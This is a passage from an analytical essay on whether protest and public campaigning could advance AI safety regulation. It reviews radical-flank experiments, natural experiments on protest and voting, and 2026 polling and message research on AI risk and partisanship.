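The fracking experiment found a gain about the same size as Simpson's, but it looks like a failure to replicate because, with roughly 150 readers per version, it was too small to tell such a gain from chance. Its clearer result was that people supported the radicals less when they appeared beside a peaceful group than when both groups were violent, by 0.54 standard deviations. The British catering result is the outlier, and its participants were unusually pro-environment, with only 6.8 percent scoring at or below the midpoint on a scale of environmental sympathy.

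The French experiment is harder to reconcile with the rest because it found no sign that extreme tactics helped a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided their 8,001 participants evenly, about 1,600 people read each version, which should have been enough to detect a gain of 0.14. The French may react differently, or the effect may depend a good deal on how the researchers presented the moderate group. A positive flank effect therefore looks possible and usually small, which makes it a poor basis for planning a campaign.

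The effects Simpson and colleagues found on opinions of the moderate group came almost entirely from radical tactics rather than radical demands. In the climate experiment, the other group's demands made no significant difference to any opinion of the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand made people identify more with the moderates but not support them more. It also reduced support for the radical group itself. Calling for an end to all use of animals for food cut that support from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99.

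This counts against the popular idea that a huge demand makes a smaller one look reasonable. Simpson's evidence suggests that PauseAI's demand for a halt would reduce its own support and, since its protests are lawful, do little to help moderate groups. An experiment in which participants read the material once can't rule out a slow shift in the Overton window over years of repetition, but there would need to be other evidence for such a shift.

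Simpson's participants were no less supportive of animal welfare or climate policy after reading about radical tactics. The gain for the moderates didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. This is mildly reassuring for campaigners who fear that disruption will split the public by party, though both issues may have started out more partisan than AI.

### A week of blockades on the M25

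Social Change Lab tried to measure a flank effect outside the laboratory. Its researchers learned in advance that Just Stop Oil would blockade the M25, the motorway around London, in the week of 7 November 2022 by climbing the gantries above it. They surveyed 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov just before the blockades, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the survey was Friends of the Earth, a large environmental charity. Ostarek and colleagues published a journal version in 2024, but the figures here are from Social Change Lab's earlier write-up.

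Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent of the public, and the average on the survey's seven-point scale rose from 4.35 to 4.41. But there was no control group, because the whole country had experienced the same events over that fortnight, including COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which opened the day before the blockades began.

The researchers therefore looked at changes within individuals. When a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by one point, their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise by 0.09 points and their identification with it by 0.14, both statistically significant links. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link with support were entirely causal, it would account for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in support. Berglund and colleagues reasonably describe the survey evidence for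 flank effects around real events as very small.

There are also doubts about the awareness measure. By the end, 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60 percent said the same of a fictitious organisation. A commenter worried that the survey had partly measured people's wish to seem well informed about the environment. Social Change Lab replied that the questionnaire briefly described both groups, so respondents knew which one was disruptive. This addresses part of the problem, but putting the descriptions side by side may itself produce the contrast between the groups.

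Social Change Lab's best argument against COP27 as the explanation is that support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* covered policies that both groups wanted, such as ending new oil and gas licences and paying for home insulation. If conference coverage had produced the whole pattern, one might expect support for these policies to have risen more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The argument has some force, but people who started following green news that week could have warmed to a familiar charity without changing their minds about oil licences.

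The survey also provided tentative evidence of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policy among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people (p < 0.001), but that comparison can't separate the effect of the protests from that of, say, reading a hostile newspaper. When they compared the same people before and after the fortnight, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.14).

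Awareness of Just Stop Oil was also not associated with greater willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab had seen willingness to act rise around an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, which blocked oil depots in April 2022. It suspected that people find it fairer to disrupt the oil industry than to disrupt drivers. If so, AI protesters would do better outside a company's offices than on a busy road, though two campaigns are weak evidence.

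### Time, officials and unfamiliar groups

Most of these experiments measured opinion minutes after people read a story, and the M25 survey reached people within ten days of the last blockade. Neither shows whether changes in opinion last, and repeated exposure could strengthen or weaken the effects. The flank effect might even reverse over time. Simpson and colleagues warned that reading about two groups in quick succession makes the difference between them stand out, whereas someone who hears about the moderates weeks later may remember only that the movement's activists throw stones.

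The participants were also members of the public, with nothing to lose by refusing the activists' demands. Firms in Baron, Neale and Rao's privacy game made concessions in return for protection, but the activists in Simpson's experiments could affect only participants' impressions. Surveys of the public therefore can't show how companies or governments would respond. A company might hurry to deal with moderates even if the public likes them no better than before, and a minister might ignore a popular group or respond to a blockade with harsher protest laws.

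The biggest difficulty in applying these experiments to AI may be that the experimenters made sure participants could tell the groups apart. Dasch's team removed participants who failed questions about what they had read. Outside an experiment, most people will never read a fair description of either group. Berglund and colleagues found the word "eco-zealots" in 32 percent of Daily Mail articles mentioning Just Stop Oil published between March 2023 and March 2025. Social Change Lab itself thinks the flank effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish. PauseAI and Stop AI are small, and their similar names make them harder to tell apart.

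Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink or turn into harm if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. They think publicly disowning illegal tactics would sharpen the contrast, so PauseAI could try that. But Dasch's team suspected that a shared past can make it harder for moderates to benefit. Their fracking article told readers that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, which is close to the real history of PauseAI and Stop AI, and the moderates made no clear gain in that case. An experiment could test this cheaply by describing the two AI groups to all participants and telling only half of them about the split.

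## Natural experiments and large datasets on protest and policy

Campaigners want to change votes and laws as well as survey answers, but researchers cannot assign real protests at random. A county with many angry conservatives will probably hold bigger anti-tax rallies and elect more Republicans, even if the rallies have no effect. People may also protest because they can see that a government is about to concede. In both cases, protest and political change occur together without the protest causing the change.

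A natural experiment uses a chance event in place of random assignment. Economists who study protest use rain, because it keeps people at home whatever their politics. If two similar counties plan the same rally and it rains in only one, a later difference in how they vote probably comes from the rally.

### Rain on the Tea Party

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held more than 500 rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They called a county rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, as 588 of the 2,758 counties did. Some places are wetter than others, so they compared counties with a similar usual chance of rain in April. They also adjusted for population, income, race, unemployment and earlier elections. Before the rallies, the rainy and dry counties had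 voted similarly.

Rain roughly halved attendance. The differences that followed were small in absolute terms, but they nearly all pointed the same way:

| Outcome | Dry places compared with rainy ones | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters in 2009, % of population | +0.082 | 0.161 |
| Protesters in 2010, % of population | +0.065 | 0.070 |
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010, % of population | +0.008 | 0.058 |
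| People strongly supporting the Tea Party in October 2010, % | +5.7 | 12.0 |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, % of population | +1.04 | 14.97 |
| Democratic votes for the House in 2010, % of population | +0.14 (not significant) | 12.76 |

Dividing the difference in Republican votes by the difference in attendance (1.04 ÷ 0.082) gives between 12 and 13 votes for each extra protester. The rallies also recruited organisers, who went on recruiting other people for a year and a half, which may explain why the effect is so large. The multiplier is very uncertain, though. Madestam and his coauthors also estimated that 440,000 to 810,000 protesters produced 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationally, or only about seven votes per protester.

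In 2010, members of Congress from dry districts also scored three to four points higher on the American Conservative Union's 0-to-100 scale, which measures how often members vote the lobbying group's way. The difference amounts to about one extra conservative vote out of 24. The gap didn't close as members got better information about local opinion, which suggests they weren't merely using the crowds to gauge it. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, but that figure is imprecise because only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired.

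The main weakness of the method is that rain falls over large areas at once. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that one day's weather provides roughly five or ten independent cases, not 2,758. If politics also varies by region, a wet region and a dry one may vote differently for reasons unrelated to any rally. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports simulations in which standard tests wrongly found an effect up to 99 percent of the time.

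To check this, Madestam's team reran the analysis using rain on 627 April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. On 9.1 percent of those days, rain appeared to shift the Republican vote share, in either direction, by more than it did on the day of the rallies, so the result for votes misses the usual 5 percent standard. When they combined all their outcomes, only 2.9 percent of the days showed a larger effect, which is more convincing.

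Rain might also affect votes by some route other than attendance. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, enough to overturn many results of this kind. This seems less worrying for the Tea Party rallies, because rain on a single day is unlikely to affect votes 19 months later except through the rallies. But rain may have made the rallies duller for those who came, or less attractive to reporters, so the estimates may include more than the effect of attendance.

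Gelman doubted the method but found the conclusion plausible. He thought that protests often annoy the average voter and work by making potential supporters more politically active. Research on the Women's March of January 2017 is consistent with this view. Rain, measured as in the Tea Party study, did not predict attendance at the march. When the researchers used other weather shocks instead, they found that protesters raised turnout in the 2018 House election and the vote share of candidates from historically underrepresented groups.

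### Civil rights protest and the 1968 election

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares nonviolent and violent protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Wasow looked at whether a county lay within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election. Among counties at least 90 percent white, those near nonviolent protests moved about 1.6 percentage points towards the Democrats, the party more closely aligned with civil rights, while those near violent protests moved 2.2 to 5.4 points away from them.

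Wasow's explanation is that activists influence what newspapers write about. Editors covered civil rights when peaceful marchers faced police violence, but editors covered riots when protesters used violence. Front-page headlines and speeches in Congress showed the same pattern, and they often came after the protests rather than before them.

He used rain to estimate how violent protest affected the vote. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. Rain that week discouraged protests, and he used this to estimate that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in the month had no detectable effect on the vote, which supports the method. Ordinary comparisons between counties gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points.

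Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the assassination or the violence, giving the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, about two points more in each affected county. Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the simulations. That figure depends on the violence having caused the two-point loss, and the loss varied only slightly between simulations, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

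The rainfall test covers only violent protest, so the evidence that nonviolence helped rests on comparing similar counties, which may have differed in ways Wasow couldn't measure. Nonviolent protest also peaked around 1964 and violent protest around 1968, by which time much else about the country had changed. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics was very different then and that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent unrest. A critic in Current Affairs (2020) objected to the question itself, arguing that the questions researchers choose shape how people see the world. That is a fair point about what deserves study, but it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

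Violence has sometimes won concessions. Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and increased local support for certain education measures. Other researchers have linked the 1960s riots to higher welfare spending under some conditions. Officials may spend money to calm a city even while voters elsewhere turn against the protesters.

### Fourteen recent movements

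The Tea Party and the civil rights movement are famous partly because they were influential, so they may make protest in general look more effective than it is. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, tried to avoid this bias by studying every large American protest wave they could identify between 2017 and 2022. They started from a database of 110,000 events and found 14 movements, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate and race. They then tracked tweets, Google searches and large surveys, including one of about 1,000 people a day.

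Online interest in a movement's subject jumped when protests began and returned to normal within two weeks. Effects on policy views, voting intentions and approval of the president were close to zero, and Gethin and Pons had enough data to rule out large effects. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Americans' views on race became more liberal, and support for Donald Trump fell. These results varied with the method, though, and the killing itself may explain part of the change.

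Gethin and Pons suggest that Black Lives Matter may have stood out because of its exceptional national media coverage. Size doesn't explain it, since three other movements in the data were larger, including the first Women's March, which drew over four million people.

Their methods could miss some effects. Their comparison of counties with more and less protest could not detect an influence that reached the whole country through television. They also compared the whole country before and after protests, but could not fully separate a protest's effect from that of the event that provoked it. Finally, they measured average opinion, which might change little even if a protest changed an election. The Tea Party and Women's March studies suggest that protest works largely through a minority who become organisers, donors, candidates or more reliable voters.

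Reviews tend to be more favourable to protest. According to Grist, a Yale review of 50 recent studies of climate protest found that it tends to shift media coverage and public opinion towards the cause, with no apparent backlash even against disruptive tactics. The French experiment on extreme climate protest had less favourable results. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* judged the evidence moderate for effects on opinion and voting, but mixed for effects on policy. A critic replying to the group's post *Protest movements* argued that counting positive studies proves little, because about 50 of every 1,000 studies of something useless would find a significant effect by chance.

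*Do protests work?* is stricter, including only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. Its author, who had donated to PauseAI's American branch and hoped to find that protest works, found five good studies of nonviolent protest, all with favourable results. One, on Black Lives Matter, failed its placebo tests, so he left it out of his main meta-analysis. Most of the remaining studies rely on rainfall, and pooling their results reduces the role of chance but can't remove a flaw they share.

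### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often cite the much larger claim that no government can withstand a movement once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. It comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. They argue that peaceful campaigns succeed more often because more people will join them and because soldiers and officials are more likely to desert a ruler in response.

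Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data whose peak participation passed 3.5 percent of the population had won. A 2020 update covering 389 campaigns found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Only 18 campaigns had reached the threshold, so the "rule" describes 16 successes out of 18. Many other campaigns won with far fewer people, and Chenoweth warned against treating the number as a target. A movement with 3.5 percent of the country in the streets usually has many more supporters who stay home, and that wider support may explain its success. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful recently, and Gethin and Pons cite work by Chenoweth suggesting that their success rate is at its lowest in more than a century.

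Chenoweth and Stephan's choice of cases limits what their data can show about regulation. They included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Small campaigns that collapsed early are missing, and historians are more likely to have overlooked peaceful failures than armed ones. Campaigns for new laws are missing too, so the data can't show how many people it takes to get a law passed.

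Toppling a ruler also works differently from regulating an industry. A dictator needs soldiers to shoot and civil servants to turn up for work, and can fall within days if enough of them refuse. A frontier AI company needs its researchers and engineers to train a model, but not the obedience of 3.5 percent of Americans, or about 12 million people, so a mass refusal by staff would be a closer parallel than a march. And a regulator has to keep enforcing a rule for years after the protests end, against companies with strong incentives to find ways around it.

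### Whose preferences become policy

If public opinion doesn't influence policy, protesters who win over the public may still fail to change policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th income percentile, and organised interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

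The views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on policy independent of the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, but the views of the affluent did have an independent effect. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported. Interest groups also had an effect, and business groups had more than groups with mass membership. This pattern favours the inside game and gives AI companies an advantage over their critics.

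Critics of the study point out that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78, which makes it hard to separate one group's influence from the other's. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 changes. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those, so middle-income Americans lost only slightly more often than they won. On this evidence, middle-income Americans usually get what they want when the affluent agree with them, but that may be because of the agreement rather than because government responds to them.

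The data also show that policy is hard to change. Even when four-fifths of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. This puts people who want new rules for AI at a disadvantage to those who want to block them.

Reviews of political organisations also find limited influence. Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed a decade of articles in leading journals and concluded that parties, interest groups and social movement organisations affected policy no more than half the time. Even that may be an overestimate, since researchers tend to study prominent issues on which someone visibly won. Amenta et al. (2010) found that most studies credit the largest movements with some influence, but that scholars had not established how much. They also reported growing doubt that whatever helps a movement recruit people also helps it win.

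### Conditions for success

Four conditions recur in this research: large numbers, nonviolence, allies in office and prior public support. The Tea Party study provides the best evidence that numbers matter in themselves, but Gethin and Pons show that protests by millions of people can leave public opinion unchanged. The case for nonviolence rests on Wasow's research on elections and Chenoweth and Stephan's research on campaigns. That case is stronger for winning over the public than for getting money from frightened officials.

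Political allies matter because protesters can't pass laws themselves. The Tea Party had Republican candidates ready to use its energy, and the civil rights movement had President Johnson. Amenta's work on American pension campaigners in the 1930s suggests that a movement facing hostile officials needs much more forceful tactics than one with allies in office. Social Change Lab's review also found that protest's effect on policy depends heavily on political structures and existing public opinion.

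A campaign can choose to be nonviolent, but it has much less control over the other three conditions, which tend to occur together. An AI bill that most voters already favour will attract friendly legislators and bigger crowds. It will also be more likely to pass, so the protests may get credit for a law that would have passed without them.

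## Surveys and message experiments on AI risk

AI safety campaigners already have one of those conditions, since most Americans favour tighter rules for AI. The campaigners disagree about whether to build a popular movement on that support or keep working through experts.

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, argued for a movement. Before ChatGPT, she wrote, AI risk lay outside the Overton window, so only the inside game had much chance. Now that the public took the subject seriously, voters could give politicians the backing to resist the industry, and companies might welcome outside evaluators to quiet their critics. Campaigners wouldn't have to draft laws, only to show what people wanted the laws to achieve. Elmore preferred the demand for a pause because it is easy to understand and makes companies prove that their models are safe. She also expected it to make smaller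 demands look moderate, but Simpson's experiments on radical demands gave that idea little support.

Social Change Lab also wants a movement, but in mid-2025 it saw little sign of one. Its article for Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), lists five ingredients: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. People liked their chatbots more than they feared them. No AI disaster had spurred people to act as Chernobyl did for the anti-nuclear movement, and AI safety had no leader comparable to Greta Thunberg. The list is plausible, but it draws on famous movements, and many forgotten ones may have had the same ingredients.

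The best-known objection is in Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks the arguments about extinction are too complicated to draw large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those people would soon outnumber the founders and choose the demands. A movement also can't change its demands as fast as the technology changes. If one had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, its central demand would now be unworkable. Opponents could accuse the movement of astroturfing, or paying for a campaign made to look spontaneous, and then dismiss genuine public concern as well. He also expects a negative radical flank effect, in which radical activists discredit moderate expert groups. Leicht would rather fund narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such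 as artists worried about copyright.

His worry about capture by other causes is realistic. A founding director of PauseAI Australia guesses that about half of its new members care much less about extinction than about other complaints, although the group tries to bring every meeting with a politician back to extinction. But Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, has a good reply in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups turn up will shape the result.

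Surveys can test several premises of this dispute. Elmore's case depends on the public agreeing with her and acting on it. Leicht's case is stronger if warnings of extinction mobilize few people, if alarm damages experts' credibility, or if public attention divides opinion along party lines. Surveys can't show whether a movement that doesn't yet exist would ask for good laws.

### What Americans say they want

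In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was conducted by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, using a randomly recruited panel, and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation.

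The answers depend on the poll and the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In 2023, 82 percent of respondents to a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, agreed that AI development should go slowly and deliberately. That year YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause in some AI research, depending on how it described the idea, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 percent when it repeated the poll. It is easier to agree that development should go "slowly and deliberately" than to support a policy such as a pause, and support for a pause would probably fall further if pollsters described its drawbacks.

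Support for regulation is broad too. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66 percent in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, with 12 percent wanting less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it also found majorities for more regulation among Republicans and frequent AI users. So Elmore is right that the public is broadly on her side, at least when people give up nothing by saying so.

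### From agreement to action

A politician can safely ignore an opinion that changes nobody's vote. Navigator Research also asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI's share rose faster than any other issue's:

| Issue | Date | Share placing it in their top five |
|---|---|---|
| AI | December 2025 | 7% |
| AI | August 2026 | 11% |
| AI | September 2026 | 16% |
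| AI | October 2026 | 21% |
| Healthcare | October 2026 | 41% |
| Jobs and the economy | October 2026 | 44% |
| Inflation and the cost of living | October 2026 | 61% |

AI had drawn level with crime and taxes as an issue people placed in their top five, but that is a low bar, and the midterm elections that November were mostly about other issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

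People feel more strongly about AI when it is about to affect their own area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre locally, including 48 percent of all respondents who were strongly opposed. Leicht expects this kind of concern to take over a movement.

The best evidence on whether people will act comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three petitions about AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they could click through to the real petition on Change.org, and about 3 percent signed. At most, about one in fourteen of those who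 said they would sign did so. The figure may understate how much people care, because signing meant leaving the survey for another website, but going to a protest takes much more effort than that.

Battiston and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle, which attributes lower mobilisation to "politicizing AI", is therefore too sweeping, because the pessimistic statement did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers followed up with 2,991 participants about two months later, they detected no remaining effect on policy preferences.

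In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers, who work for advocacy and communications groups, advise campaigners to build support by focusing on everyday harms.

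This method ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place might still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, and a single badly chosen one about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone acted on the messages, and the most compelling theme may not be the one that gets people to a meeting. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

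Other surveys, using different lists of concerns, found different top concerns. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. In Navigator Research's poll, 44 percent put safety and security among their top two concerns, ahead of the economy. But that option combined scams, cyberattacks and weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the result does not separate fear of fraud from fear of extinction.

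Social Change Lab calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". In a funding proposal on the website Manifund, it planned to test messages about several harms on about 1,600 people, with at most 200 people seeing each of eight versions. If they signed petitions at the rate Battiston found, each message would get about six signatures, far too few to tell which messages work better.

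Campaigners are already promoting their messages without waiting for the results. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. Such deals are a cheap way to get attention, which is only the second rung of the ladder of outcomes.

### What alarm costs

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms of AI have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. Participants were more worried about present harms to begin with, and the catastrophic headlines made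 them more worried about catastrophe without reducing that concern. This is good evidence that one concern doesn't displace the other among readers. But legislators have limited time, so the two causes may still compete for a place in a bill.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages should avoid mentioning extinction because reminders of death make people defensive, which leads them to reject the message. The broader evidence on frightening messages doesn't fit this well. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants, and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. It found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and they worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger.

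Much of that research concerns health, where the remedy is often something a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated. A campaign about extinction risk from AI can offer people only a small part in a political effort that may fail. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that the task was to persuade people "that they can make a difference", and Tannenbaum's results support him.

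Scientists also worry that campaigning will damage their reputation for objectivity. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Different versions ranged from reporting a finding to calling for a particular policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on emissions from coal plants, an equally specific demand, did not measurably hurt his credibility. An AI researcher can probably call for regulation without losing the public's trust, though the experiment tested a single post by a stranger rather than years of warnings.

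Years of warnings raise the problem of false alarms, which weather forecasters know well. After about three-quarters of American tornado warnings, no tornado occurs in the warned area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states a decade later, the false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. The residents also didn't have an accurate idea of how often their local warnings were wrong.

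A simple rule shows what is at stake for someone deciding whether to warn the public. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, b the harm that the warning would prevent if it is, and k the harm done by lost credibility if it isn't. Speaking is better than silence when

p × b > (1 − p) × k

Suppose b is 100 and k is 5, in any units. Raising the alarm is then worthwhile if p is above about 5 percent. If earlier failures have made credibility so valuable that k is 50, p has to be above 33 percent. The threshold is also 33 percent if k is still 5 but the public does so little in response to warnings that b is only 10. This is why the gap between 43 percent and 3 percent matters. The enormous harm of extinction doesn't by itself justify raising the alarm, because b counts only the part of the harm that raising the alarm would prevent.

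A campaigner has some control over k. Someone who announces that AI will kill everyone by a certain year will look foolish if it doesn't, but a forecast of a 10 percent chance wouldn't be refuted. The public may still treat it as wrong, since even a well-judged 10 percent warning comes to nothing nine times out of ten. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Developers have since trained far more powerful systems without a catastrophe. The letter didn't predict that systems just beyond GPT-4 would cause one, but its critics can still call it a false alarm.

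Staying silent has drawbacks even when the danger is uncertain. Elmore pointed out that if safety advocates don't speak to the public, the industry and politicians will do so without them. People who wait until they are sure before speaking may also have very little time left to win support.

Alarming messages can also reach people who may turn to violence. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reported that he had written about extinction risk and had apparently posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language.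 Leicht expects opponents to use incidents like these against moderates. Transformer counters that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning have not produced the violence one might expect if frightening messages reliably radicalised people.

### Party division

Climate change shows how an issue can become partisan. Most voters don't study the science, so they take cues from politicians they trust or distrust. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) examined American news coverage of climate change and found that it carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. Democratic messages tended to increase before Republican voters' scepticism did. On this account, many Republicans were reacting against the other party more than following their own. A friendly politician can therefore harm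 a cause by becoming its most visible champion.

The American parties have changed places on AI. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats in 2021, and by 2025 the two were level. Polls in 2026 found Democrats more worried:

| Date and pollster | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021, Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 45% | 31% |
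| June 2025, Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| September 2026, AP-NORC (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| October 2026, Navigator Research | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 34% | 46% |
| October 2026, Navigator Research | Want more regulation | 61% | 74% |

Only the two Pew rows use the same question, so the later gaps don't measure how quickly opinion changed. A likely reason for the change is that President Trump began supporting the industry. He has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Democrats may be reacting against Trump, much as Republicans once reacted against Democrats on climate change.

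The partisan divide over AI is still much smaller than the one over climate. More than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, although their president disagrees. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of Labow's respondents trusted neither. Republican politicians also disagree with each other. The Contentious Politics of AI Network recorded a White House attack on an AI transparency bill proposed by Utah Republicans, and the attack provoked a billboard campaign. But the Democratic Party has increasingly opposed data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. If Merkley and Stecula's account holds for AI, safety campaigners need Republican champions more than further support from Sanders.

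The administration and its allies have also attacked the campaigners' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into adopting rules that would burden its smaller rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund the industry's election spending, has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money".

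Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had backed a California law whose main requirements don't apply to developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a fair answer for that law, but other rules could still favour large companies, which can more easily pay for compliance staff. Even if a company profits from a warning, the warning may still be true. The charge makes little sense against PauseAI, which sells no AI and wants to stop Anthropic along with everyone else.

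Accusations about funding can do damage even when they are wrong. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior officials were already tracking who funded AI safety groups and readily dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors. Voters seem to care about independence too. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 21 percent included AI companies. A warning about AI may therefore carry more weight when it comes from someone AI companies don't pay.

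## Studies of how pay, ownership and grants shape judgement

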